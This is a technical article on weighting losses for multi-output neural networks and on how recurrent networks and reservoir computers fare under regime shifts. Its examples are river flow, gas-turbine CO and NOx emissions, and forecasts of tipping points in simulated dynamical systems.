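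Limited capacity does less harm than limited data if the targets are standardised. Suppose the network above can learn only one feature, which explains all the predictable variance of either the clean target (0.9) or the noisy target (0.2). Learning the clean target's feature reduces plain MSE 4.5 times as much as learning the noisy target's, and inverse-variance weights raise this ratio to 36. Both losses therefore lead the network to learn the clean target's feature, and equal weights cause trouble mainly by letting it fit noise.

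### Rivers of different sizes

An LSTM that simulates flow in hundreds of catchments has one output, but each catchment acts like a separate target with its own scale. The usual training loss in this field comes from Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*. For $B$ catchments, it is

$$\mathrm{NSE}^* = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\frac{E_b}{(s_b + 0.1)^2}$$

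Here $E_b$ is the sum of the squared errors over the days of catchment $b$, and $s_b$ is the standard deviation of its flow during the training period. Despite the name, lower values are better. For a single catchment, the denominator is constant, so MSE and NSE have the same minimum. Across catchments, they weight errors differently. If a wet river has a standard deviation of 5 mm a day, a dry river has one of 0.2 mm, and the network makes errors of one standard deviation on both, the wet river contributes 625 times as much to the MSE but only about twice as much to the basin-averaged loss. The contributions are still unequal because the 0.1 added to $s_b$, which prevents very large losses in rivers with almost constant flow, is half the dry river's standard deviation.

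Replacing MSE with this loss raised the mean NSE from 0.23 to 0.39 for an LSTM that was not given the catchments' fixed attributes. A few catchments with very negative scores can greatly lower the mean, and dry catchments are the most likely to have such scores, so a typical catchment may not have improved by a similar amount.

The basin-averaged loss corrects for size but not for noise. It divides by the total variance of the flow, as standardisation does, so a river with a best possible NSE of 0.9 and one with a best possible NSE of 0.2 get almost the same weight. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) also points out that a version of this loss sums over the available days without dividing by their number, which unintentionally gives more weight to catchments with longer, more complete records.

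### Letting the network learn the weights

The noise variances are usually unknown, so Kendall and colleagues learn one per target together with the network's weights. They train $s_k = \log\sigma_k^2$ instead of the variance itself because it can take any value and avoids division by zero. The loss for each target becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s_k}\,\mathrm{MSE}_k + \tfrac{1}{2}s_k$.

For a given network, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_k^2$ to zero gives

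$$\sigma_k^2 = \mathrm{MSE}_k$$

Substituting this back into the loss leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \log \mathrm{MSE}_k$ plus a constant. With learned weights, a 10% cut in the MSE of the clean target therefore lowers the loss by as much as a 10% cut in the MSE of the noisy one, and changing a target's units only adds a constant to the loss.

The same formula has two weaknesses. The learned variance is the total training error, so the loss gives less weight to a target that the network fits badly for lack of capacity, just as it would to a noisy one. The logarithm also falls without limit as the error approaches zero, so a network large enough to memorise one target in a short record can keep lowering the loss by doing so, while the learned weight on that target keeps growing.

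Kendall and colleagues tested the method on street images, not on time series. A network trained only to estimate depth had an error of 0.640 pixels. Training it to recognise objects as well cut the depth error to 0.573 with the best fixed weight they tried and to 0.533 with learned weights. Some other fixed weights gave a higher error than training on depth alone.

*Hapi* (2026) reports a more relevant comparison, although its network is a transformer and has no recurrent state. The network forecasts four land-surface variables, including river discharge, across the United States. The paper compares three versions, trained with uniform weights, fixed scales and learned scales, on data from 2024. At the threshold for a once-in-100-years flood, the F1 score was 0.345 with uniform weights, 0.382 with fixed scales and 0.460 with learned scales. F1 penalises both missed floods and false alarms,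 and equals 1 for perfect warnings. Learned scales reduced the MAE only slightly compared with fixed scales. Each version was trained only once and such floods are rare, so the differences could partly reflect chance.

### A variance that depends on the inputs

A single noise variance per target is often too simple. A river gauge is less precise in a flood than at low flow, and emissions fluctuate more when a turbine changes load. In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed a network with two outputs per target, a mean $f(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, trained on the Gaussian loss

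$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x)$$

The network can reduce its penalty for errors in a noisy part of the input range by predicting a high variance there. Plain MSE is the special case where the variance is fixed.

The predicted variance also covers errors that are not noise. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points from a noiseless sum of a straight line and two sine waves. Networks too small to fit the curve predicted a high variance where their errors were large. Methods based on disagreement among several networks missed these errors, because networks that are too small to fit a curve can all agree on the same wrong fit. A large predicted variance is therefore a useful warning, but the modeller cannot tell from it whether a better sensor or a larger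 network is needed.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that this loss can also prevent the network from learning the mean. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{f(x) - y}{\sigma^2(x)}$$

Early in training, a network fits some parts of the data better than others. Its predicted variance grows to match the errors in the badly fitted parts, which shrinks the loss gradient there. Further training then mostly improves the parts that already fit well, which lowers their variance and gives them still more weight.

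In the simplest example, a sine wave with very little noise, a network trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million training steps. With plain MSE, the same task took about 100,000 steps. In data on a sliding object, the Gaussian loss gave too little weight to the most important points, which recorded the object's physical interactions.

The same mechanism could make a network neglect a rare regime in a river record. Suppose that 5% of days are floods, on which the network's error variance is 2, and that the variance on other days is 0.05. Floods then make up 68% of the unweighted squared error. If the predicted variances match the errors, dividing by $\sigma^2$ makes every day contribute equally on average, so floods make up only 5% of the weighted squared error. Reducing their weight is right if floods are inherently unpredictable. If the network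 has not yet learned them, the lower weight makes them harder to learn, and its flood errors would raise the overall error in a later, wetter regime.

Seitzer and colleagues correct this by multiplying the loss of each point by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, which they treat as a constant when computing gradients. The derivative becomes

$$\frac{f(x) - y}{\sigma^{2 - 2\beta}(x)}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss. With $\beta = 1$, the mean trains as it would under MSE while the network still learns a variance. The recommended starting point is 0.5, and in the river example floods would then make up about 25% of the weighted squared error. In the sliding-object task, the test error was 0.0192 with the original loss, 0.0064 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.0068 with plain MSE. Plain MSE was best or statistically tied for best on all twelve small regression datasets, compared with seven for $\beta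 = 0.5$ and five for the original loss. Adding a variance output may therefore not improve accuracy if a modeller needs only the mean.

*Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses the corrected loss with $\beta = 0.5$ to train an LSTM that predicts a mean and a variance for each component of a system's response.

### Scales and variances from an earlier regime

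The scales in these losses all come from the training period and can be wrong for a later regime. Suppose a river's flow had a standard deviation of 4 mm a day in the wet training years and 2 mm a day in a later drought. The same squared error then counts four times as much in the drought's NSE as it did in the basin-averaged training loss, so training does not penalise these errors enough for the drier regime.

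A target that varies little during training can cause the opposite problem. Turbines produce more CO when combustion is cooler and incomplete, as it can be at partial load. Suppose a turbine ran at full load throughout training and its CO averaged 1.5 mg/m³ with a standard deviation of 0.5. A later reading of 20 mg/m³ at partial load would have a standardised value of 37. If the engineer then retrains a joint network with the old scales, a few such hours can outweigh thousands of hours of NOx data in the loss.

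A learned variance describes the scatter around the early mapping but does not show whether that mapping still holds. For example, a network that learns a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a 95% interval extending about 0.59 on either side of its prediction. If the response later shifts by 0.6, the interval contains only 48% of the observations, even though the noise has not changed.

Some modellers instead train several networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten LSTMs on 1980–2005 data from 269 catchments in western Canada and tested them on 2013–2022, where the median NSE was 0.75. The errors were about twice as large as the spread implied on most days, and 18 times as large on the 603 days when a river exceeded its highest flow from the training years.

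The factor of 18 overstates the failure somewhat. The spread leaves out measurement noise, so some excess is normal, and gauges are least reliable in record floods. Selecting days by their observed flow also tends to select days on which the networks were badly wrong. When Gallant and Wilson grouped the days by predicted flow instead, the factor rose from 2.1 on ordinary days to 4.3 in the highest tenth. This increase is still large, and multiplying every spread by the same constant cannot correct it. Flows above the 99.9th percentile of the training years were 2.3 times as frequent in the test years as the earlier record implied.

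The spread ranked the predictions well by size of error. But ranking the days by predicted flow alone worked almost as well, so the spread's ranking mostly reflected the fact that high flows are harder to predict.

The spread of an ensemble can also grow sharply in unfamiliar conditions. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, had operating data from 57 turbines but NOx measurements from only one. They first trained LSTMs on the turbines without emissions data to predict the next values of the operating variables, then trained them on NOx from the measured turbine. The combined loss included Gaussian terms for NOx and the operating variables, weighted to keep NOx the main task. Each network also had an output that estimated its own reliability, trained on the network's errors on the measured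 turbine.

On that turbine, the MAE in normalised units was 0.202 overall and 0.070 for the tenth of predictions with the highest estimated reliability. On the other 56, the prediction intervals were about eight times as wide for inputs that resembled the training data, and wider still for inputs that did not. Wider intervals are appropriate for unfamiliar machines, but those turbines have no NOx measurements, so no one can check whether the intervals are wide enough.

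The team also combined several signals into a trust score and set its thresholds on the measured turbine, which had 6,401 high-trust samples, 68 medium and 4 low. The lower thresholds were therefore set using very little data. On the other turbines, 45% of samples were rated high-trust and 4% low. These high-trust samples had a predicted standard deviation of 0.66, twice that of the high-trust samples on the measured turbine, so the same label probably means larger errors.

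### Five years of CO and NOx from one turbine

The effect of a later regime on two pollutants is easiest to see when measurements of both continue into that regime. *Predicting CO and NOx emissions from gas turbines* (Kaya, Tüfekci and Uzun, 2019) provides 36,733 hourly records from a turbine in north-western Turkey, covering 2011 to 2015. The nine inputs include air temperature, turbine inlet temperature and energy output. The turbine ran at 75% to 100% of full load.

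The study used extreme learning machines, which have one hidden layer of random, fixed weights and a trained output layer, much like reservoir computers without the recurrence. Each result is an average over 50 such networks. The study trained separate networks for CO and NOx, so the relative weight of the two gases in a shared loss can't explain the results.

They chose the network settings by leave-one-year-out tests on 2011–2013, then tested on 2014–2015. Errors are in mg/m³.

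| Target | MAE, 2011–2013 | MAE, 2014–2015 | $R^2$, 2011–2013 | $R^2$, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 4.57 | 10.37 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| CO | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The NOx error more than doubled, but $R^2$ hardly changed because Kaya and colleagues computed it as the squared correlation between predictions and observations. Other studies use $R^2$ to mean the NSE formula, which is different. Adding 10 mg/m³ to every prediction, or doubling every prediction, leaves the correlation unchanged.

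The NSE is affected by both changes. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\alpha$ the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the observations, and $b$ the average error divided by the standard deviation of the observations. Then

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2 - b^2$$

With $r = 0.78$, $\alpha = 0.78$ and no average error, the NSE and the squared correlation are both 0.61. If the predictions are too high or too low by one standard deviation of the observations, the NSE falls to −0.39 but the squared correlation stays at 0.61.

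By a rough estimate from the published scores, the late NOx predictions may have been worse than a constant forecast equal to the late mean. If the early errors were unbiased and roughly normal, their MAE of 4.57 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 5.7, and the $R^2$ of 0.67 then implies that NOx had a standard deviation of about 10 mg/m³. In the later years, the root-mean-square error was at least as large as the MAE of 10.37. If NOx varied about as much then as before, the NSE was below the constant forecast's score of zero.

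A constant offset of about 10 mg/m³ would produce this combination of scores, but Kaya and colleagues do not report the average error, and predictions with the wrong amplitude could have contributed. The cause of any shift is also uncertain. *Application of Neural Network in the Prediction of NOx Emissions* (2022), which used the same data, concludes that the training set must include recent records because the turbine degrades, but a recalibrated or drifting sensor could have a similar effect.

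The two pollutants also show how noise estimates go out of date. In the early years, the networks left 33% of the variance in NOx and 45% in CO unexplained, so a joint network would have needed only slightly unequal weights, about 3.0 and 2.2. If squared errors grew in proportion to the squared MAE, they were about five times as large for NOx in the later years and twice as large for CO. An interval based on the early NOx errors would then have been less than half as wide as needed.

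Kaya and colleagues reduced the errors on later data by dropping the inputs with the weakest linear relation to each pollutant. Dropping air humidity and exhaust pressure cut the NOx error from 10.37 to 7.27, and keeping only five of the nine inputs cut the CO error from 1.32 to 0.89. Exhaust pressure has a correlation of 0.96 with energy output and 0.98 with the pressure after the compressor, so the early data could not determine its separate effect well. Even a small change in how these quantities moved together would then spoil the predictions, as it did with temperature and sunlight in the river models. This explanation is plausible, but Kaya and colleagues did not test it.

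### The method that won on 2013

Kaya and colleagues also compared ways of combining the 50 networks. They trained the networks on 2011 and 2012 and used 2013 to choose the settings. They then combined the networks' predictions by taking a plain average, training a random forest, or training another extreme learning machine. They trained both of these combining models on the 2013 predictions and tested all methods on 2014–2015. The table shows the NOx results.

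| Combination method | Hidden units per network | MAE, 2013 | MAE, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 512 | 5.52 | 7.91 |
| Plain average | 2,048 | 5.41 | 10.77 |
| Random forest | 512 | 4.74 | 11.29 |
| Random forest | 2,048 | 5.00 | 11.91 |
| Further network | 512 | 8.86 | 24.05 |

The random forest did best on 2013 but worse than the plain average on later data, with an error of 11.29 against 7.91. It had learned to correct the networks' errors in that one year, and those corrections may not suit other years. Like the tree models on the icebreaker, it could not predict values outside its training range. The additional network, fitted without a penalty on large weights, did worst. Its MAE reached 66,400 mg/m³ when each of the 50 networks had 2,048 hidden units, although the turbine never emitted more than 120 mg/m³.

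The figure of 7.91 benefits from hindsight, however. A modeller who preferred the plain average would have chosen 2,048 hidden units, because they did slightly better on 2013, and ended up with an error of 10.77, barely better than the forest. The two settings differed by 0.11 on the validation year but by almost 3 on the test years.

For CO, the forest was the best method both on 2013 and later, when its MAE was 0.93 against 1.05 for the best plain average. Validating on 2013 was therefore a good guide to later performance for CO but a poor one for NOx. The later results were also hard to foresee from 2013, because networks trained on 2011–2012 had an NOx error of about 5.4 that year, not much above the 4.57 from the leave-one-year-out tests.

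### GRUs, LSTMs and nearest neighbours on a steady turbine

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Turbine CO and NOx Emission Data Set* (2019) comes with instructions to train on the first three years of the Turkish record and test on the last two, 2014 and 2015. Potts and colleagues tested their LSTMs on other turbines, as did Zeinalipour, Barriere and colleagues (2025) in *Application of Machine Learning Models for Carbon Monoxide and Nitrogen Oxides*, so neither study shows whether memory would have helped in those years.

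Zeinalipour and colleagues had 113,675 records from August 2019 to April 2021, all from steady operation at full load. They trained a GRU and an LSTM for each pollutant, along with six other methods. One of these, nearest neighbours, averages the emissions of the four most similar training records, with more weight on the closest. Errors in the table are percentages of the observed value, averaged over the test set.

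| Method | NOx | CO |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| GRU | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| LSTM | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Linear regression | 8.1% | 66.3% |

For comparison, Kaya and colleagues' early NOx error was about 7% of the turbine's mean NOx concentration, and their late error was about 16%. Nearest neighbours scored lowest on both measures of absolute error for both pollutants, while the GRU had the lowest MSE for CO.

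Nearest neighbours surprisingly beat the recurrent networks, despite having no memory and hardly any training. This result would be less surprising under a random split. Records average about one every eight minutes over the whole period, so most test records would then have a near-copy in the training set, which nearest neighbours would find directly.

Zeinalipour and colleagues do not state how they drew the test set, so leakage is only an inference. A turbine at steady full load may also return to the same conditions repeatedly, in which case looking up similar past records would work well even on a later period. Checking how close in time each test record is to its neighbours would help to distinguish these explanations. If the four closest records usually come from the same hour, the scores measure interpolation between adjacent readings, and errors are likely to be larger on the next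 year's data.

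## Systems whose governing parameter drifts

Turbines wear and climates warm gradually, so early data may already contain signs of the change that later brings a new regime. Recurrent networks have used such signs to forecast behaviour that was almost or entirely absent from their training data. The strongest evidence comes from simulations, where researchers know the true law and can check the forecast against it.

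### A population that turns chaotic

A dynamical system is a process whose present state determines its next state by a rule. One of the simplest is the logistic map, a model of an animal population that breeds once a year:

$$x_{t+1} = p\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the population in year $t$ as a fraction of the largest possible one, and the parameter $p$ sets its growth rate. At $p = 3.84$ the population settles into a cycle of 0.149, 0.488 and 0.959. If $p$ slowly falls to 3.83, these values change only slightly, to 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Just below 3.8284 the stable cycle disappears and the population becomes chaotic. It never repeats itself, tiny differences between starting values grow exponentially, and the values spread from about 0.16 to 0.96.

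A qualitative change of this kind between one fixed parameter value and another is a bifurcation. When the parameter drifts past the critical value, the abrupt change in the system's behaviour is a tipping point.

A modeller who recorded only the years with $p$ between 3.84 and 3.83 would have three narrow clusters of values. If they knew that the rule was quadratic in $x$, they could forecast the chaos from these clusters, because three points determine a parabola and the trend in $p$ shows how the parabola is changing. A flexible network could fit the same clusters with infinitely many other curves.

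Some regimes reveal less of the rule than others. At $p = 2.8$ the population settles at a single value, 0.643, which gives only one point on the parabola. Random disturbances would help, because each one pushes the population away from that value and shows how the rule acts nearby.

### A reservoir computer with a clock

In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, Patel and Ott (2022) tested whether a reservoir computer could forecast a tipping point and the dynamics after it. They trained it on simulated records that ended before the transition, while the system mostly stayed in a small part of the range it would later cover.

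Their main example was the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. The reservoir for it had 2,000 units, whose states $r_t$ change at each step according to

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,r_t + \alpha \tanh(A r_t + W_{\mathrm{in}} u_t + b)$$

The vector $u_t$ holds the inputs, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the states change. The method has four steps:

1. Draw the weights in $A$ and $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ at random and never change them. Each unit receives signals from about three other units and from one input.
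2. Run the training record through the network and store the unit states at every step.
3. Fit the output layer by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts the next state of the system from the unit states, the latest inputs and a constant, which takes 6,015 trained weights for the Lorenz system.
4. Close the loop at the end of the record, so that each prediction becomes part of the next input.

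The network's inputs are the three variables and a clock, a number that rises by the same small amount at every step. The drifting parameter is not an input, so it is hidden like the doubling coefficient in the earlier example $y = ax$. The clock shifts where some of the units operate on the hyperbolic tangent curve, so the fixed weights produce a slightly different rule at each step. The clock keeps running during the forecast, so the rule keeps changing.

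Patel and Ott also added a random error to each prediction, drawn from the network's errors on the training record, to imitate disturbances in the real system. Because the output layer receives the inputs directly, the network's output is not bounded as an LSTM's is. The network can therefore predict values outside the training range, but its closed-loop forecasts can also diverge.

### Forecasts beyond the transition

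In the first test, the Lorenz parameter $\rho$ followed $154 + 8e^{t/100}$. It reached 162 when training ended at $t = 0$ and passed the critical value of about 166 at $t \approx 40$. The system repeats a cycle below that value and becomes chaotic above it, visiting a much larger range of states.

Patel and Ott repeated the test on 1,000 simulated records. The forecasts started out periodic and then turned chaotic, and the distribution of states in the chaotic phase closely matched the true one. However, the forecasts turned chaotic later than the true systems. They were still periodic at $t = 60$, when the true systems were already chaotic, but had become chaotic by $t = 80$.

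The table shows the results of this and the other tests. The Ikeda map models light in an optical cavity, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes patterns such as those in an unstable flame front.

| System and transition | Random disturbances | Forecast the transition? | Forecast the later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, cycle to chaos, wide drift in training | None | Yes, but late | Yes |
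| Lorenz, cycle to chaos, narrow drift in training | None | No | No |
| Lorenz, cycle to chaos, narrow drift in training | Small | Yes | Yes |
| Ikeda map, small to large chaotic range | Enough to cause occasional bursts | Yes | Yes |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, cycle to chaos | None | Yes | No |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, cycle to chaos | Very small | Yes, with a timing error | Yes |
| Lorenz, steady state to chaos | Small | Yes | No |
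| Lorenz, steady state to chaos, hybrid model | Small | Yes, but late | Yes |

In the narrow drift, $\rho$ rose by less than 0.1 during training, from 165.5 to 165.6. Without disturbances, the forecast stayed on the cycle although the true system became chaotic at about $t = 200$. With small random disturbances at every step, the same drift and length of record were enough for the network to forecast the change to chaos. Patel and Ott attribute this to the disturbances knocking the system off its cycle, which let the network learn how the system behaves nearby.

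The Ikeda result is weaker evidence of extrapolation because the disturbances occasionally pushed the system into the larger range during training, so the record contained rare examples of the later behaviour. When the disturbances were too weak to do this, the forecasts were not consistently accurate. Patel and Ott also excluded forecasts that diverged to very large values, which made up fewer than 5% of the total.

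The forecasts also depended heavily on the network's settings. Patel and Ott chose these by testing candidates on two withheld stretches of data. They used a short stretch just before the forecast to measure step-by-step accuracy, and a long one from before the training data to check whether the forecast kept the right distribution of states. When they repeated the first Lorenz test and chose the settings by short-term accuracy alone, the forecasts missed the transition and never became chaotic. The network chosen this way differed from the original only in the strength of its internal connections (0.5 instead of 0.8).

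### A transition that jumps to a distant regime

The reservoir failed on a hysteretic transition, one that does not reverse when the parameter returns to its earlier value. The Lorenz system has two steady states that become unstable at $\rho \approx 24.74$. Just below that value, a chaotic regime also exists, but the behaviour of a system in one of the steady states does not reveal it. Once the steady state becomes unstable, the system moves to the distant chaotic regime.

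After training on a record that fluctuated around a steady state, the reservoir correctly forecast that the state would become unstable. Its output then diverged to values far outside the system's range. Patel and Ott hypothesise that a network trained only on data from before a transition can usually forecast the later behaviour only if the transition is not hysteretic.

They then combined the reservoir with a physical model, a version of the Lorenz equations with two of the three constants doubled. That model alone could not forecast the transition correctly, because its own transition came at a much higher value of $\rho$. The combination forecast the transition and a chaotic regime similar to the true one, and more than 99% of its 2,000 forecasts made the transition. However, the physical model used the true course of $\rho$ over time, which the plain reservoir did not have.

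### Giving the network the parameter

A network that receives the time instead of the parameter can only continue the trend of the training period. It cannot detect a departure from that trend, such as when a government cuts emissions or an operator changes a turbine's schedule. A network that receives the parameter itself can forecast for any future course of the parameter, if the modeller can measure it and specify its future values.

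Köglmayr and Räth (2023), in *Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems*, used a next-generation reservoir computer, which replaces the random network with past values and their products. They multiplied the governing parameter by a scaling factor and added the result to each of these values and products. For each of two simulated systems, they trained the model on seven samples, each recorded at a different fixed value of the parameter.

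One system was a model of an electrical grid whose voltage collapses when the parameter reaches 2.989820. The recurrent network predicted the collapse at 2.989819. This error is larger than it looks because the system's behaviour depends on the sixth decimal place of the parameter. The last periodic stretch begins only 0.000036 below the collapse, and the error is about 3% of that distance.

The other system was a food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator, with the carrying capacity $K$ as the parameter. Here the training samples came from a smaller part of the range. The model accurately predicted the nearest transition, at $K = 0.96075$, where the predator population jumps. It predicted that the predator would die out at 0.99875 instead of 1.00050 and reappear at 1.027 instead of 1.04, so the error was about seven times as large for the more distant event. After the predicted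 extinction, the model's predator density went to minus infinity instead of zero. The model also wrongly predicted a periodic regime inside the training range, between two samples that did not have one.

These figures are for the best-performing scaling factor. For the food chain, increasing the factor slightly moved the predicted extinction past its true position and then removed it from the forecast. Köglmayr and Räth suggest choosing the factor with validation data. In practice, those data would have to come from before the transition, where several factors may fit about equally well.

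Meiyazhagan, Sudharsan and Senthilvelan (2021), in *Model-free prediction of emergence of extreme events*, gave the parameter to an LSTM. They simulated a particle sliding on a rotating wire, with the strength of the varying rotation, $\epsilon$, as the parameter. They trained the network at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and forecast the motion at 0.061, then trained it at 0.081 and forecast at 0.112. Both forecasts followed the true series closely, and they concluded that the network had learned the system's nonlinear behaviour.

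The experiment does not support a claim about new regimes. Rare extreme swings occur at $\epsilon$ = 0.081 and 0.112 but not at 0.05 or 0.061, so each forecast stayed within one kind of behaviour. The parameter was also constant during training, so as an input it acted only as a constant offset, and the data contained no information about the effect of changing it. The main forecasts were only one step ahead, and in a smooth motion the next value is close to the last one. A comparison with a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, would have shown how much the network added.

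The network trained on the narrow Lorenz drift failed for a related reason. The parameter had moved too little for its effect to show. The grid and food-chain models succeeded after training on seven different values of the parameter. A network can therefore extrapolate the effect of a driver only if the driver, or something that varies with it, changed noticeably during training.

### A longer sequence under the same law

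Good results on sequences longer than those in training do not necessarily show that a network generalises to new regimes. Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-Linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction Coupling Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM to predict the average stress in a metal plate with a hole from its deformation history, which affects the stress because metal hardens as it deforms permanently. They simulated 10,000 loading paths and used 70% for training. Each path had four segments, and in each segment the deformation moved steadily towards a new random target.

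They then tested the network on one path with eight segments and 201 steps, twice as long as any training path. The cumulative error was about 3.0%, compared with 1.65% on ordinary 101-step test paths, but it was no larger in the last four segments than in the first four, so the internal state had not drifted.

The law and the material were the same in both cases, and each new segment resembled those in the training paths. Only the accumulated permanent deformation, which grows with every segment, is likely to have left its usual range. Its effect is small because hardening in this material scales with the accumulated deformation to the power 0.3, so doubling the deformation increases the hardening by only 23%. A hotter plate or a different alloy would be a new regime, because the same deformation would cause a different stress.

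### Dating a transition from a trend in stability

Forecasting when a system will reach a tipping point takes less information than forecasting what it will do afterwards. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, cut the record into overlapping windows, each short enough that the governing parameter hardly changes, and fit a reservoir computer to each. From each fitted network they calculate how quickly a small disturbance would fade. They then fit a low-order polynomial to these values over time and extrapolate it to the time when disturbances would stop fading.

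In the logistic map, for example, a small disturbance near the steady state changes by a factor of $2 - p$ each year. If $p$ rises by 0.001 a year from 2.5, this factor goes from −0.5 to −0.7 in 200 years. A straight line through these values reaches −1 after another 300 years, when $p = 3$ and a two-year cycle does replace the steady state.

The trend can also be curved. Suppose $x$ changes at the rate $\mu - x^2$, which has a stable steady state only while $\mu$ is positive. Small disturbances then fade at the rate $2\sqrt{\mu}$. If $\mu$ falls from 1 to 0.64 in 36 years, this rate falls from 2 to 1.6, and a straight line through these two values reaches zero 144 years later. If $\mu$ keeps falling at the same pace, the steady state disappears after only 64 more years. A polynomial can bend, but a modeller has to guess from early data how sharply the curve will bend later.

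In simulations with a steadily drifting parameter, Li and colleagues estimated the stability values closely and predicted the transitions without using the parameter as an input. Their baseline, a reservoir computer without parameter input, missed the transition in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Patel and Ott had forecast such a transition using only a clock in place of the parameter, so the baseline's failure may be due to its design or settings.

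Li and colleagues also applied the method to eight measured records that end in a transition, including a power grid before a failure, a laboratory culture of bacteria under light stress and a sediment core from the Mediterranean. They labelled the last 30% of the period before each transition as the warning period and measured how well each method separated it from the rest. Their method had the highest or nearly the highest AUC on all eight records. But every record contained a transition, so the test does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm in a system that never tips. For the most irregular records, they removed windows with large outside disturbances for all methods.

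Their best-known application concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the ocean current system that carries warm water north. From sea surface temperature and salinity since 1900, they estimate that it could reach a tipping point around 2064 if the trend continues. Fitting the trend only to values from 1996 onwards moves the date to before the middle of the century, more than a decade earlier. Faster warming could explain the steeper recent trend, as Li and colleagues suggest, but a system with a square-root curve like the one above would also steepen as it approached its tipping point. No record exists of this circulation tipping under modern conditions, so the estimate depends on the extrapolated curve.

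The method also assumes that a transition occurs because a slowly changing parameter crosses a critical value. Li and colleagues have not validated it for systems that tip because the parameter changes too fast for them to adjust. Their tests on measured data mainly used systems near a steady state.

### What early data cannot determine

The failure at the hysteretic transition fits the proof by Göring and colleagues, in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024), that data from one basin of attraction cannot in general determine the behaviour in another. Their goal is a learned model that behaves like the true system from every starting state, not only those in the data. Training that only improves the fit to data from one basin does not favour such a model, and more data from the same basin do not help.

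Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this argument to tipping points. They distinguish a change in the distribution of states from a topological change. Two systems are topologically equivalent if one can match their paths one to one while keeping their direction, for example by stretching or bending the space of states. A cycle remains equivalent to its former self if it grows larger, but not if it gives way to chaos. They conclude from the 2024 paper, which Durstewitz co-wrote, that the problem is intractable in its general form.

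The successful forecasts of chaos are consistent with this result, because the data from before those transitions did not determine what followed, as the two Lorenz networks with different settings showed. One of them extended the rule correctly because its structure and settings favoured a smooth continuation that happened to be close to the truth. In the logistic map, the assumption that the rule is quadratic likewise allows a correct extension. A smooth continuation is a guess if the later regime depends on a part of the rule that did not affect the early data, as in the hysteretic case.

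Field records usually provide less information for training than simulations do. Patel and Ott trained their reservoir on a long record of every variable in the Lorenz system as its governing parameter drifted smoothly. A hydrologist has rainfall, temperature and river flow but no direct measurement of the whole groundwater store, and the record may contain only one drought.

Durstewitz and colleagues nevertheless argue that forecasters should try to reconstruct the system behind a series instead of only extending its patterns. Their example is a single simulation, in which they trained a recurrent network on a nerve cell that fires in bursts while a parameter drifts. The network correctly predicted that the cell would switch to steady firing, which it had not done in the training data. They also discuss the main objection, that most measured series are noisy, incomplete and subject to outside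 events, so knowledge of those events may matter more than the dynamics. They reply that such networks can take outside influences as inputs and have worked on measured data such as brain recordings. Adding inputs helps with measured influences, but not with unmeasured ones that leave no trace in the series.

### Pretrained forecasters under drift

A pretrained forecaster learns from a large collection of unrelated series, then forecasts a new one from its recent values without further training. Its training data may therefore include series that drifted, even if the new one has not yet drifted. In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested this approach with Chronos, a transformer trained on about 100 billion observations, none from simulated dynamical systems.

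On 135 chaotic systems without drift, Chronos received 512 values and forecast the next 300. Its larger versions were more accurate than all but one of the models that Zhang and Gilpin trained on the same 512 values, including an LSTM and a next-generation reservoir computer. The short record may have hurt the recurrent models, which usually need more data. Zhang and Gilpin traced much of Chronos's skill to a simple mechanism they call context parroting, in which the model finds an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and repeats what came next.

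They then imposed a drift by shrinking each series over time, multiplying the value at step $t$ of a series of length $T$ by

$$f^{\,t/(T-1)}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the original size left at the end. The further they lowered $f$ from 1, the less accurate Chronos became.

Copying explains the loss. With $f = 0.5$ and a series of 812 values, the swings have shrunk to about 65% of their original size when the forecast begins. A pattern copied from the start of the series is therefore about 1.5 times the correct size at first, and twice the correct size by the end of the forecast. Zhang and Gilpin expect models that can represent a trend directly to do better, but they report the drift test only for Chronos.

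Weak drift harmed the forecasts less. On measurements of a real double pendulum that slowly lost energy, the error grew with the forecast horizon much as it had on the systems without drift. In both tests the change was gradual, and neither series crossed a tipping point, after which there may be no pattern to copy.

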